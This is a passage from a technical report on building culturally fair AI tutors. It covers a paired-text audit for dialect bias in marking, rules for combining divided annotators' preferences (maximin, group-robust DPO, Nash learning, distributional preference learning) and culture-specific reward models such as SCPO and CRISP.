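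AI drafts can pull writers away from Western styles as well as toward them. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American workers write to a supervisor in their own languages. Each person wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. Both groups moved toward the style of whichever draft they received. Japanese participants moved furthest with the direct draft and Americans with the indirect one.

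Arithmetic could explain part of that pattern. Suppose a Japanese worker's own emails score 7 on a ten-point scale of indirectness, and the two drafts score 8 and 2. If she moves halfway toward each draft, her score rises to 7.5 with the indirect one but falls to 4.5 with the direct one, a larger change even though she accepted the same share of both. The researchers also chose the drafts that differed most in style, so everyday drafts would probably have smaller effects.

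The experiment suggests that whoever sets the default style of a tutor's drafts has a good deal of influence. Neither study shows that preference training caused the style of the suggestions, since both used finished models. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, a 2026 paper on academic writing, cites evidence that non-native English speakers use AI help more than native speakers do. It infers that this steers their writing toward American norms, but does not measure the effect.

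Direct evidence on AI grading is more limited. The closest design is in *Style over Substance?* (2026), which examines language models as reviewers of scientific papers. It rewrites a paper in styles typical of native or non-native writers while keeping the content the same. The rewrites add no grammatical errors, which could otherwise justify a lower mark.

A tutor's friendly comments are poor evidence that its marks are fair. Mire and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and others suggesting that alignment can hide a model's racial biases without removing them.

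### A paired-text audit

Developers can adapt these designs to check a tutor. The audit below uses AAL and science homework, but it would also work for Indian English or a regional variety of German.

1. Ask at least 40 speakers of the variety to write 200 short answers to science questions between them, all scientifically correct. People fluent in both varieties then write a standard version of each answer, and a second group confirms that the two versions mean the same thing. Avoid machine translation, since it may have changed the results in *Rejected Dialects*.
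2. Make two more copies of each standard answer, one with a few typing mistakes and one with a scientific error.
3. Give each version to the tutor in a fresh conversation. Ask it to restate the pupil's claim and then to mark the science out of ten. People who don't know which version the tutor saw check the restatements.
4. Compare marks within each set of versions, so that differences between pupils or topics don't affect the result.
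5. In separate conversations, ask for feedback on the AAL texts. Say in some that the text is for a formal essay and in others that it is for a diary, and leave the purpose out of the rest. Record whether the tutor leaves the dialect alone, calls it an error or explains both forms.

Suppose the marking test gives these results:

| Version of the answer | Claim restated correctly | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
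| Standard, correct science | 200 of 200 | 8.00 |
| Standard, typing mistakes | 200 of 200 | 7.90 |
| Standard, scientific error | 200 of 200 | 6.00 |
| AAL, correct science | 180 of 200 | 7.15 |

The AAL answers score 0.85 marks lower on average, although their science is correct. To see why, the developers separate the 180 pairs in which the tutor interpreted both versions correctly from the 20 in which it misinterpreted the AAL one. Suppose the standard answers average 8.0 in both groups, while the AAL answers average 7.5 when interpreted correctly and 4.0 when misinterpreted.

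Where the tutor understood the pupil, dialect still cost 0.5 marks. If the same penalty applies to all 200 pairs, misunderstanding explains the other 0.35 marks:

0.5 + (20/200) × (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.85

In the other rows, answers lose 2 marks for a scientific error, four times the dialect penalty. They lose only 0.1 for typing mistakes, so the tutor isn't simply marking down anything that looks untidy. If the gaps within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.5 marks, 180 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.2, small enough to distinguish a gap of 0.5 from zero. With 40 pairs, the margin would be nearly as large as the gap.

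The two parts of the loss need different remedies. More AAL in the training data might reduce misunderstanding, and the tutor could ask the pupil what she meant when it is unsure. To reduce the penalty on answers the tutor understood, developers should first check the marking instructions, because a phrase such as "well written" could be lowering the science mark. A teacher who wants to reward standard English can give it a separate mark, so the pupil can see what she lost and why.

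The feedback test has no single right answer, so pupils, parents and teachers from the community should first say what they want the tutor to do for each kind of writing, as in the deference test. Suppose 75% want it to point out standard forms in a formal essay and 15% want that in a diary. A tutor that corrects 70% of the texts in both cases would roughly match their preferences for essays but correct diaries far too often. The raters should also say whether they want the tutor to call "be working" a mistake or explain it as a different form, since parents who want their children to learn standard English may still object to calling it a mistake.

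To find the cause, developers can repeat the marking test on the model before post-training, after instruction tuning and after preference training. The untuned model may not follow marking instructions, so developers may have to compare the probabilities it assigns to high and low marks. If the 0.5-mark penalty first appears after preference training, the next step is the three-tutor comparison suggested for deference, with AAL speakers as one of the two groups. If the penalty was already there after instruction tuning, as most of the gap was in the study by Ryan and colleagues, changing how preferences are combined probably won't be enough to remove it.

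## Keeping one model but changing how preferences are combined

If the three-tutor comparison shows that merging two communities' labels caused a failure, the developers may still have to ship one tutor. They can then change the rule that combines the labels. The available rules have different aims, and several need data that a standard preference dataset lacks.

The test case is again the pupil who thinks her teacher is wrong. The 60 annotators in the objection camp rank open objection (C) first, a respectful question (M) second and acceptance (D) last, while the 40 in the deference camp rank them M, D, C. When the three types were equally common, the standard fit put M first. In the first of the two populations described earlier, the objection camp values M at 0.9 and C at 1, while the deference camp values M at 1 and C at 0. In the second, the objection camp values M at 0.1 and C at 1,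 while the deference camp values M at 1 and C at 0.9.

### The highest average

Maximising average utility gives M in the first population and C in the second. To apply this rule, developers need to know how strongly people feel. They can learn this from ratings or from a separate reward model for each group, weighted by the group's size. They also need a common scale. Scaling everyone's utility from 0 to 1 is a moral choice, because it treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for each person.

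An average can hide a large loss to a few people. Suppose that sharing pupils' full chats with teachers is worth 0.9 to 90% of pupils and 0.2 to the rest, while sharing a summary is worth 0.6 to everyone. Full sharing has the higher average, 0.83 against 0.60, but leaves one pupil in ten much worse off than sharing a summary would.

### The best outcome for the worst-off group

The maximin rule looks only at the group that does worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look for the policy that maximises

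(lowest group average of r_g(x, y)) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r_g is the reward model for group g. Their method first sorts annotators into a fixed number of groups. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts his or her labels, refits each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats until the groups settle. During policy training, each step finds the group that currently does worst and moves the policy toward that group's reward.

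The maximin answer is M in the first population and C in the second, and in each case the worse-off camp gets 0.9. A policy that mixes answers can do slightly better. With 9% C and 91% M in the first population, or 90% C and 10% M in the second, both camps get about 0.91.

Comparisons alone don't determine these utilities. If developers added ten points to every score in one group's reward model, the model would fit that group's labels equally well, but the group would then never count as the worst off. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point for each group, such as its average score for the starting model's answers. Comparisons also don't reveal the scale if annotators always choose the same answer from a given pair, so the two populations would again look the same.

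Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. They first showed that a single reward model predicted a smaller group's choices poorly. When two simulated groups were the same size, it predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 72% and 42%. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, judging by the first group's preferences and then by the second's.

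| Simulated groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF seems to have had equal groups in its training data, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. It shows gains of 8, 2 and 3 points for the second group. The test used only 50 prompts, so the two smaller gains could be chance. GPT-4 also both supplied the preferences and judged the answers. The results suggest that maximin can help a minority with little loss to the majority when the groups' wishes are compatible. Contested norms are harder because the groups may want opposite things.

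The method also needs a reward model for every group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this by changing DPO directly. (They shorten the name to GRPO, which more often refers to an unrelated algorithm, group relative policy optimisation.) They minimise the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss:

minimise over π: highest value over g of L_DPO(π; labels from group g)

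Each group has a weight. When training draws a pair from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of a step size times the loss, corrected for group size. It then rescales all the weights to add up to one and updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.3 and 0.9, one round with a step size of 1 changes the weights to about 0.35 and 0.65.

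Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on opinion data from groups around the world. They report significantly better results for the worst-performing groups and smaller gaps in loss between groups than with non-robust baselines.

The method adds the group's name or description to the prompt, so the trained model can answer each group differently. Developers who want a tutor to behave the same way for every group must leave this information out. The method then favours M in both populations, because it uses only the labels. A group can also have a high loss without being poorly served. If its members split evenly on every pair, its loss can't fall below 0.69 under any policy, while a unanimous group's loss can approach zero. Training may therefore keep adding weight to the group with the most internal disagreement, even when no single policy could fit it better.

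### Between the average and the minimum

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give a family of rules that runs from one aim to the other:

combined score = (1/α) log [average over people of exp(α × person's score)]

The combined score is defined as the ordinary average when α = 0. As α becomes more negative, low scores count for more, and in the limit the formula returns the lowest score.

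For full chat sharing, the combined score falls from 0.83 at α = 0 to 0.61 at α = −5 and 0.43 at α = −10. The summary scores 0.60 at every α, so it overtakes full sharing at an α just below −5.

Park and colleagues link the lower limit to leximin, a rule that compares the worst-off people first and, if they tie, the next worst-off. Suppose two answers are both worth 0.2 to the worst-off pupil, but one is worth 0.9 to everybody else and the other 0.6. Maximin ranks the two answers equally, but leximin ranks the first higher. The formula also ranks the first higher at any finite negative α, although both scores approach 0.2 in the limit.

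The algorithm learns features of answers from everyone's comparisons, then learns a separate set of weights on those features for each person. It combines the personal scores and trains one policy on the result. Park and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons, so the method is better suited to a panel whose members each judge many pairs than to a crowd whose members each judge one or two.

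### Who counts as a group

Maximin protects only the groups that the developers define. Suppose two countries are each 60% objection camp and 40% deference camp, and each camp has the same utilities in both countries. Each answer then has the same average utility in both countries, so maximin over countries gives the same result as averaging over everybody, and the 40% get no extra protection.

Chakraborty and colleagues group people by their choices, which avoids relying on country labels. But the groups will reflect whatever divides the annotators most, which in general chat data may be whether they prefer long answers. In the simulations, the method placed every annotator correctly after four rounds, but those annotators came from two clearly defined groups. To group annotators by their views on deference, developers should use only response pairs about that norm and have each person judge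 several.

Most people also belong to several groups. A pupil in Chennai may speak Tamil at home, attend a state school and come from a religious family. MaxMin-RLHF puts each annotator in exactly one group. If annotators declare their groups, developers can count each person in all of them, because they can still find the group with the lowest average when groups overlap.

Averages for overlapping groups can still hide people who do badly. Suppose Tamil speakers in private schools and Hindi speakers in state schools average 0.9, while the other two combinations, equally large, average 0.5. Both languages and both types of school then average 0.7. Treating each combination as a separate group reveals the problem but leaves little data for each group. Five regions, three school types and four home languages make 60 combinations, so a sample of 500 would have about eight people in each. Even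 if every combination truly averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between individuals, the lowest of the 60 measured averages would be around 0.46 by chance. Training would then favor that group even though its true average was the same as the others'.

### Whether maximin gives a small group a veto

Critics object that maximin lets a small group with extreme preferences decide for everybody. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their objective may be overly conservative and may reduce average performance. In the chat-sharing example, maximin chooses the summary, and would still choose it if full sharing harmed 1% of pupils instead of 10%.

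A group that dislikes every available answer can have even more influence. Suppose answer X is worth 0.9 to most people and 0.10 to a small group, while answer Y is worth 0.3 to most people and 0.12 to the small group. Maximin chooses Y, so most people lose 0.6 so that the small group gains 0.02.

One reply is to minimise the largest shortfall of any group from its own best answer. X leaves the small group 0.02 short and Y leaves everyone else 0.6 short, so this rule selects X. It still selects M in the first classroom population and C in the second. Because a shortfall is a difference between two scores, there is no need to choose a zero for each group, but the groups' scales still have to match.

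Another reply is to use a moderately negative α instead of taking the minimum. At α = −10, full sharing scores lower than the summary when it harms 10% of pupils, but higher, at 0.65, when it harms 1%. The result therefore depends on a group's size as well as its loss. Ramesh and colleagues also explore a compromise between the worst-case and standard objectives.

Defenders of maximin can add that a small group should sometimes prevail. In the Pell Grant example, the low-income minority had far more at stake. But the rule that protects them also empowers groups with unreasonable demands, so developers have to judge each group's claims. They can exclude some answers, such as those that confirm a factual error, before applying any rule.

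### Why annotators may misreport

Once annotators know the rule, some can gain by lying. Under the standard fit, the objection camp gets its second choice, M. If its members falsely rank M last, M's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.4, D's rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and C's stays at 0.6, so C, the camp's first choice, wins. C would still win if only 21 of the camp's 60 members lied.

Maximin especially rewards exaggeration. In the second population, the deference camp values C at 0.9. If its members claim C is worth nothing to them, C's reported minimum falls to 0 and M wins with a minimum of 0.1. They gain 0.1, and the objection camp loses 0.9.

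Park and colleagues show that one person can shift the combined result alone by misreporting their preferences. In their example, annotators state how strongly they favour each of two answers as percentages that add up to 100. One annotator's honest report would be 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second, while all the others report 20% and 80%. The rule takes the lowest percentage for each answer and rescales the two to add up to 100. Honest reports give minimums of 20 and 40, which rescale to 33% and 67%. If the first annotator instead reports about 87% and 13%, the minimums are 20 and 13.3, and the result is the 60% and 40% that annotator wanted, however many others disagree.

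Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a method from auction theory that charges people for the effect of their bids on others. The developers choose a measure of distance, d, between two sets of percentages, and then set

result = the p that minimises the sum of d(P_i, p) over all annotators i

charge to annotator i = (the others' total distance from the result) − (their lowest possible total distance if i had not taken part)

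where P_i is annotator i's report. An annotator's total cost is the distance between the result and his or her true opinion, plus the charge. The second part of the charge doesn't depend on i's report, so i wants to minimise the total distance from the result to i's true opinion and everyone else's reports. An honest report makes the rule minimise exactly that.

Suppose one annotator favours an answer at 0.6 and four others at 0.2, and d is the squared difference. Honest reports give a result of 0.28. The first annotator's distance from it is 0.102 and the charge is 0.026, for a total of 0.128. Reporting 1.0 would move the result to 0.36 and cut the distance to 0.058, but it would raise the charge to 0.102 and the total to 0.160, so the annotator no longer benefits from lying.

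The mechanism assumes somebody can impose the charges. Park and colleagues suggest a regulator might use taxes, or a large company might adjust payments to annotators. Neither seems suitable for pupils, and a fixed charge matters less to a wealthy parent than to a poor one. The proof also assumes people act alone and all weigh distance against money in the same way. If the first annotator cared ten times as much about the result, reporting 1.0 would cut the total cost from 1.05 to 0.68. The assumption of equal weighting is a serious limitation because strong feelings are common on contested norms.

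Hired annotators who don't know how their labels will be combined have little reason to lie. The risk of lying is greater when a school asks an organised group of parents for labels and explains in advance how it will count them.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback trains on people's preferences between pairs of answers without turning them into a score for each answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that scores force preferences into a consistent order, while real preferences can form a cycle.

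The method sets up a game between two policies. Each gives an answer to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. Including the KL penalty, the payoff to π against an opponent π′ is

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + β KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, with τ in place of β. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy alone.

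Without the penalty, the solution for a single prompt is a maximal lottery. The margin of y over z is P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y). A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the answers whose expected margin against any other set is at least zero. In the classroom example, C beats both M and D by a margin of 0.2, so the lottery assigns C probability 1. Adding more D-type answers wouldn't change this, although it can change the winner under the standard fit.

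If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery picks among the answers at random. In the earlier example with three equal camps, each answer has a one-in-three chance of being picked. This treats the three views equally, but two classmates who ask the same question could get opposite advice.

Nash learning's main theoretical advantage is its low distortion, the worst-case ratio defined earlier. The proof takes one step with the inequality used for RLHF. A maximal lottery p wins at least half its comparisons with the best answer y*, so the upper bound on win rates gives

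0 ≤ η [L U(p) − ℓ U(y*)], and therefore U(y*) / U(p) ≤ L/ℓ

For large η, L/ℓ is about η/2. The proof for RLHF requires two such steps, so its upper bound is the square of this ratio. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with a KL penalty, the guarantee still holds against any policy that stays at least as close to the starting model, whatever that model is. RLHF can do exponentially badly in that setting.

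The guarantee depends on annotators wavering more when two answers are close in value. If they do, as in the earlier example with a choice sharpness of 5, Nash learning gives the better answer in both populations. If annotators never waver, it gives C in both, and the average value in the first population is 0.60 instead of the 0.94 that M would have given.

Switching from the standard fit to Nash learning would move the deference camp from its favourite answer to C, its least favourite, so a minority can lose when developers adopt a newer rule.

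Training needs a preference model that reads two answers together, and an opponent that produces answers to compare. The opponent can be the current policy (self-play) or a blend of it with a fixed policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) tested several blends and used a KL weight (β) of 0.008. In the classroom example, with a starting model that gives the three answers equally often, the trained model would still give C more than 99.9% of the time at that weight. At β = 0.1, the equilibrium is about 64% C, 31% M and 5% D. This is less extreme than the RLHF result at the same β because win probabilities, unlike rewards, can't exceed 1.

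### Treating disagreement as risk

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version fits an average and a spread to each answer, using the same normal-curve formula as the GPT-5.1 study. The categorical version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels. Developers can then rank answers by a low point in the range, such as the score an answer has a 1% chance of falling below. An answer that some people love and others hate has a wide range, so this risk-averse ranking moves it down.

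The researchers tried both versions in the HH experiment described earlier. The table lists the new results alongside the standard model's and shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model trained on the mixed data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
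| Average and spread, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, ranked by 1% point | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the cautious ranking, because both versions did worse than the standard model when ranked by average. The reward model trained only on harmlessness labels was safer still, but its helpfulness accuracy was 49.5%, no better than chance. The researchers tested how the reward models ranked prepared answers, so the results don't show how a chatbot trained with those models would behave.

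The method can also reveal hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than the spread within each answer. In the first version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the figures depend on the version, they are useful for comparing datasets but not as absolute measures.

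In the classroom example, the version with an average and spread can match all three win rates almost exactly. It gives C the highest average and a wide spread, and gives M and D narrow spreads, with M slightly above D. The cautious ranking then puts M first, D second and C last, although 60 of the 100 annotators rank D last and nobody ranks it first. It does this in both populations, so in the second it rejects an answer that nearly everybody would have liked. Cautious ranking also penalises disagreement over length or an ambiguous prompt, because the spread includes that disagreement too.

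### Margins that reflect disagreement

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, make a smaller change to the standard loss. If k of n judges prefer the first answer in a pair, the margin is

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

and the loss for a label becomes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m). A unanimous pair has a margin of 1, a six-to-four split 0.2 and an even split 0. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the judges agree.

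Ideally several people would judge each pair, but this is expensive, so Padmakumar and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3 70B produce ten judgements for each. Three people then estimated, for 150 test pairs, how many of ten users would prefer each answer. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.47 to 0.66 for pairs from PRISM, which was not in the training data. It rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several acceptable answers and hardly changed for those with one correct answer. The correlation fell slightly for two of the six datasets.

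Each dataset supplied only 25 test pairs, so the PRISM result is encouraging but uncertain. The target was also three people's guesses about other users' choices rather than their actual choices. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic judgements may misrepresent groups and that their method doesn't settle how to treat minorities fairly. Language models poorly reproduced differences between teachers in different countries, so developers should use human judgements for contested norms.

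Margins can even increase the leading answer's lead. If the 100 annotators' own votes set the margins in the classroom example, the fitted scores become about 2.19 for M, 1.67 for C and 0 for D. M's lead over C grows from 0.31 to 0.52 because the margin for M's unanimous win over D raises M's score. At β = 0.1, the policy would then give C less than 1% of the time, down from just under 5%.

### Matching the rule to the aim

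The last column assumes annotators who never waver and, for the first two rules, that the developers have measured people's utilities separately.

| Aim | Rule | Data needed | Answer for the pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the most good on average | Average utility | Ratings on a common scale, or a reward model for each group and the group's size | M in the first population, C in the second |
| Help the worst-off group | Maximin or leximin over groups | Group labels, or enough judgements per person to infer groups; strength of preference on a common scale | Mainly M in the first population, mainly C in the second |
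| Avoid fitting any group's labels badly | Group-robust DPO | Comparisons with group labels | M, if the prompt leaves out the group |
| Remove the incentive to lie | Mechanism of Park and colleagues | Percentages from each person, and charges that somebody can enforce | Depends on the distance measure |
| Follow majorities, and mix answers when they form a cycle | Nash learning | Comparisons, even one per person | C |
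| Avoid answers that divide people | Distributional preference learning with cautious ranking | Ordinary comparisons | M |
| Separate scores more where people agree | Margins scaled to disagreement | Several judgements per pair | M, with a larger lead |

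## Training separate or adjustable reward models for different cultures

All the rules for combining labels produce one tutor, so at least one camp must accept the other's answer or a compromise. Developers can instead keep the camps' judgements separate and let the tutor's advice vary. Researchers call this pluralistic alignment, a term that covers several aims.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of pluralistic alignment. The table shows how each form applies to the pupil who thinks her teacher is wrong, using the 100 annotators from the earlier example.

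| Form | What the model does | What the pupil gets |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Covers every reasonable answer in one reply | An account of all three options: open objection, a respectful question and acceptance |
| Steerable pluralism | Follows a named view, group or value | Advice that fits the view her family or school has stated |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Open objection 60% of the time, a respectful question 40% |

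Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Somebody has to decide which answers meet that standard, and including too many produces false balance. With steering, somebody has to decide which views a user may ask for, and a label as broad as "Indian" can hide differences among the people it describes. Distributional pluralism suits simulated opinion surveys better than tutoring, because the advice a pupil gets depends on chance, as it can with Nash learning, and the model gives harmful views in proportion to how many people hold them.

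A developer must also specify whose preferences the tutor should reflect. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows why this matters with an example that can be adapted to schools. Suppose 80% of people in half of a country's schools favour open objection, and 20% do in the other half. A tutor that favours it 20% of the time in the first half and 80% in the second would match the national average of 50%, but be 60 points out in every school.

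Wu and Bodhwani also sorted 29 papers by form of pluralism and by population. They found 16 cases of steering toward a country or subgroup, but no eligible work on Overton pluralism within such a group. So there is little evidence on whether a reply presented as covering "the views in your community" does cover them.

Developers can build an Overton-style tutor by generating several perspectives and merging them. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, uses separate models for different communities and another to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give the range of views directly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* lists reward models fitted to particular users or groups as a way to steer a model.

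Ordinary preference training may already push models toward Overton pluralism. Lake and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that training seems to reduce variety largely because it removes unhelpful answers and produces longer ones that combine several answers from the starting model. This may explain some of the collapse described earlier, but not the repeated names in the stories about doctors, since a two-sentence story has little room for alternatives.

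### SCPO: one reward model for each country

The simplest way to steer is to take a general reward model and continue training it on one country's labels. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, add two steps to this, filtering and weighting, and call the result SCPO. It works as follows:

1. A "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data, scores both answers in each of the country's pairs. The difference is g = r_glo(x, y_w) − r_glo(x, y_l), where y_w is the answer that the local annotator chose.
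2. The developers drop the pair if σ(g), the global model's predicted chance of that choice, is at or above a threshold τ. The global model already agrees with such pairs, so they teach it little about the country.
3. Each remaining pair gets the weight W = min(1, exp(g / T)). The temperature T (which Oh and colleagues write as β) controls how sharply the weights fall.
4. The developers fine-tune a copy of the global model on these pairs, multiplying each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by W.

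Suppose a Chilean annotator prefers the respectful question (M) to open objection (C), and T is 1. If the global model scores M 0.2 points below C, the pair gets a weight of 0.82. If it scores M 3 points below C, the weight is 0.05.

Oh and colleagues used PRISM ratings from seven countries and set aside about 15% of the participants in each for testing. They excluded the United States and Britain, which they treated as representing the majority view. The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer that the local participant had rated higher. The global reward model is a small one from the OpenAssistant project.

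| Country | Global model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tuned SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |

For Mexico, the global model did little better than chance. Ordinary fine-tuning on local labels accounted for about 3.6 points of the 4.9-point average gain. The remaining 1.3 points are less certain because the team seems to have chosen the threshold using the same test pairs.

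The gain from SCPO also disappeared with Tülu 3, a larger and more recent global model. It averaged 62.6% on its own, 62.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 61.8% with tuned SCPO. A developer with a strong general reward model may therefore gain little from either kind of fine-tuning on a dataset this small.

Oh and colleagues also compared the scores with answers to international opinion surveys in four countries. Average similarity rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, though Australia's figure fell slightly. But they had picked countries where SCPO had already done well on PRISM.

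### Whether to damp the sharpest disagreements

SCPO gives the least weight to the pairs on which a country differs most from the global model. In the tuned version, τ is 0.7, so the training data also include pairs on which the global model mildly agrees with the local label. These pairs make up about 30% of the remaining pairs, and all get full weight.

Oh and colleagues reason that a large disagreement is more likely to be a mistake or an endorsement of something harmful. Some of their examples support this, including one of the most extreme cases, in which a reply about slicing a cheesecake ran on into program code.

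However, the global model can also be wrong. A Canadian participant asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese, and preferred an ordinary reply to a text that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language". The global model scored the rejected text 6.25 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the participant's sensible label would get a weight of about 0.002.

The next table shows the effect of emphasizing disagreement more in training. The last column covers only the test pairs where the local label contradicts the global model.

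| Training method | All test pairs | Pairs that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtering without weighting | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Extra weight on sharp disagreements | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| Tuned SCPO | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone does worse than chance overall, probably because a reward model trained mainly on the global model's errors learns to reverse the global model's scores, even where they were right. Some damping therefore seems justified with these data. But tuned SCPO still gets more than 70% of the contradicting pairs wrong, which are where a country's distinctive views would appear. This is partly obscured in the overall figure because the global model already agrees with about 59% of the test labels.

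On a contested norm, this damping can treat a community's sincere dissent as error. RE-PO, the method described earlier that gives less weight to labels that look wrong, has the same weakness. Developers can check a suspect label by showing the pair to several more people from the same community. If those people agree with the first annotator, the label is probably not a mistake and could keep its full weight. Developers can't run this check on PRISM because only one person judged each prompt.

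### CRISP: a reward model trained on written norms

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started from written statements of custom instead of local people's choices. The team collected 1,636 norms, such as the German custom of opening a gift on receiving it, from three existing test sets. Language models, mainly GPT-5.5, turned the norms into everyday situations that didn't state them, then tested and revised the situations. This left 4,192 situations from 19 cultures, including 222 that the team set aside as a test called NormCompass.

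Other language models wrote answers to each situation. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read each answer alongside the norm and scored the answer from 1 to 5. The team paired answers with different scores and fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to these preference pairs.

The reward models were tested by best-of-16 selection, in which a language model writes 16 answers to a question, the reward model picks one, and an evaluator grades that answer.

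| How the answer was picked | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| General reward model, 70 billion parameters | 3.83 | 55.4 |
| CRISP, 4 billion parameters | 3.92 | 60.2 |

The lead of 0.09 on NormCompass is weak evidence, because GPT-5.6 Sol graded both the training answers and the test. A reward model trained to imitate a grader should do well when that grader scores the test. The results on CultureForest, a separate benchmark with its own automatic checker, are more convincing. On that benchmark, all seven general reward models in the comparison picked worse answers than random selection did.

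No local people scored the training answers. As a check, two annotators marked 100 responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But two people can hardly represent 19 cultures, and they could see the norm as they marked. Their agreement with the model shows that it can judge whether an answer fits a written norm, but not that people in the culture accept the norm or would prefer the answer.

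The larger effect appeared when Yuan and colleagues trained policies against different rewards. The table gives the policies' CultureForest scores.

| Reward used in training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 24.0 | 29.4 |
| CuSiR, a mix of cultural, social and politeness scores | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| CRISP | 57.6 | 60.1 |

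Training on the general reward cut both scores by more than half, even when the researchers excluded badly formatted replies. The same training raised Qwen3-4B's NormCompass score from 3.27 to 3.52, so the drop would have been easy to miss. The reward's generality can't fully explain the drop, because CuSiR includes a judge that is given the cultural norm, and policies trained with that judge also collapsed.

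Politeness may be part of the problem. In one of the team's examples, a German employee receives a leaving present from colleagues. CRISP gave a higher score to opening it in front of them, while the general reward models gave a higher score to thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. On a larger set of such comparisons, the general models were also less reliable at rejecting polite answers that broke the norm.

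CRISP assumes that a culture has one appropriate answer in each situation, which fits a custom about gifts much better than a contested classroom norm. If the written norm for a country were "pupils don't contradict teachers", every answer that helped a pupil object would get a low mark, whatever families at her school thought. Yuan and colleagues warn against treating the norms as rules for every member of a group. Before using this method for norms about deference or monitoring, a developer would need local people to write the norms, say where they disagree and judge a sample of the answers.

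### Learning a setting for each person

Developers can infer a setting for each person from that person's choices, which avoids the need for country labels. Training a separate reward model for every pupil would take far too much data, so these methods share most of the model across pupils and learn only a few numbers for each one.

Variational preference learning (VPL; Poddar et al., 2024) uses an encoder to compress a person's comparisons into a short list of numbers, z. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so its score becomes r(x, y, z). PAL (Chen et al., 2025) describes each person as a weighted mixture of a few typical sets of preferences, called prototypes.

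A simplified version of PAL has two prototypes. One scores C at 2, M at 1 and D (acceptance) at 0. The other scores M at 2, D at 1 and C at 0. If a pupil's weight on the first prototype is w, her scores are:

- C: 2w
- M: 2 − w
- D: 1 − w

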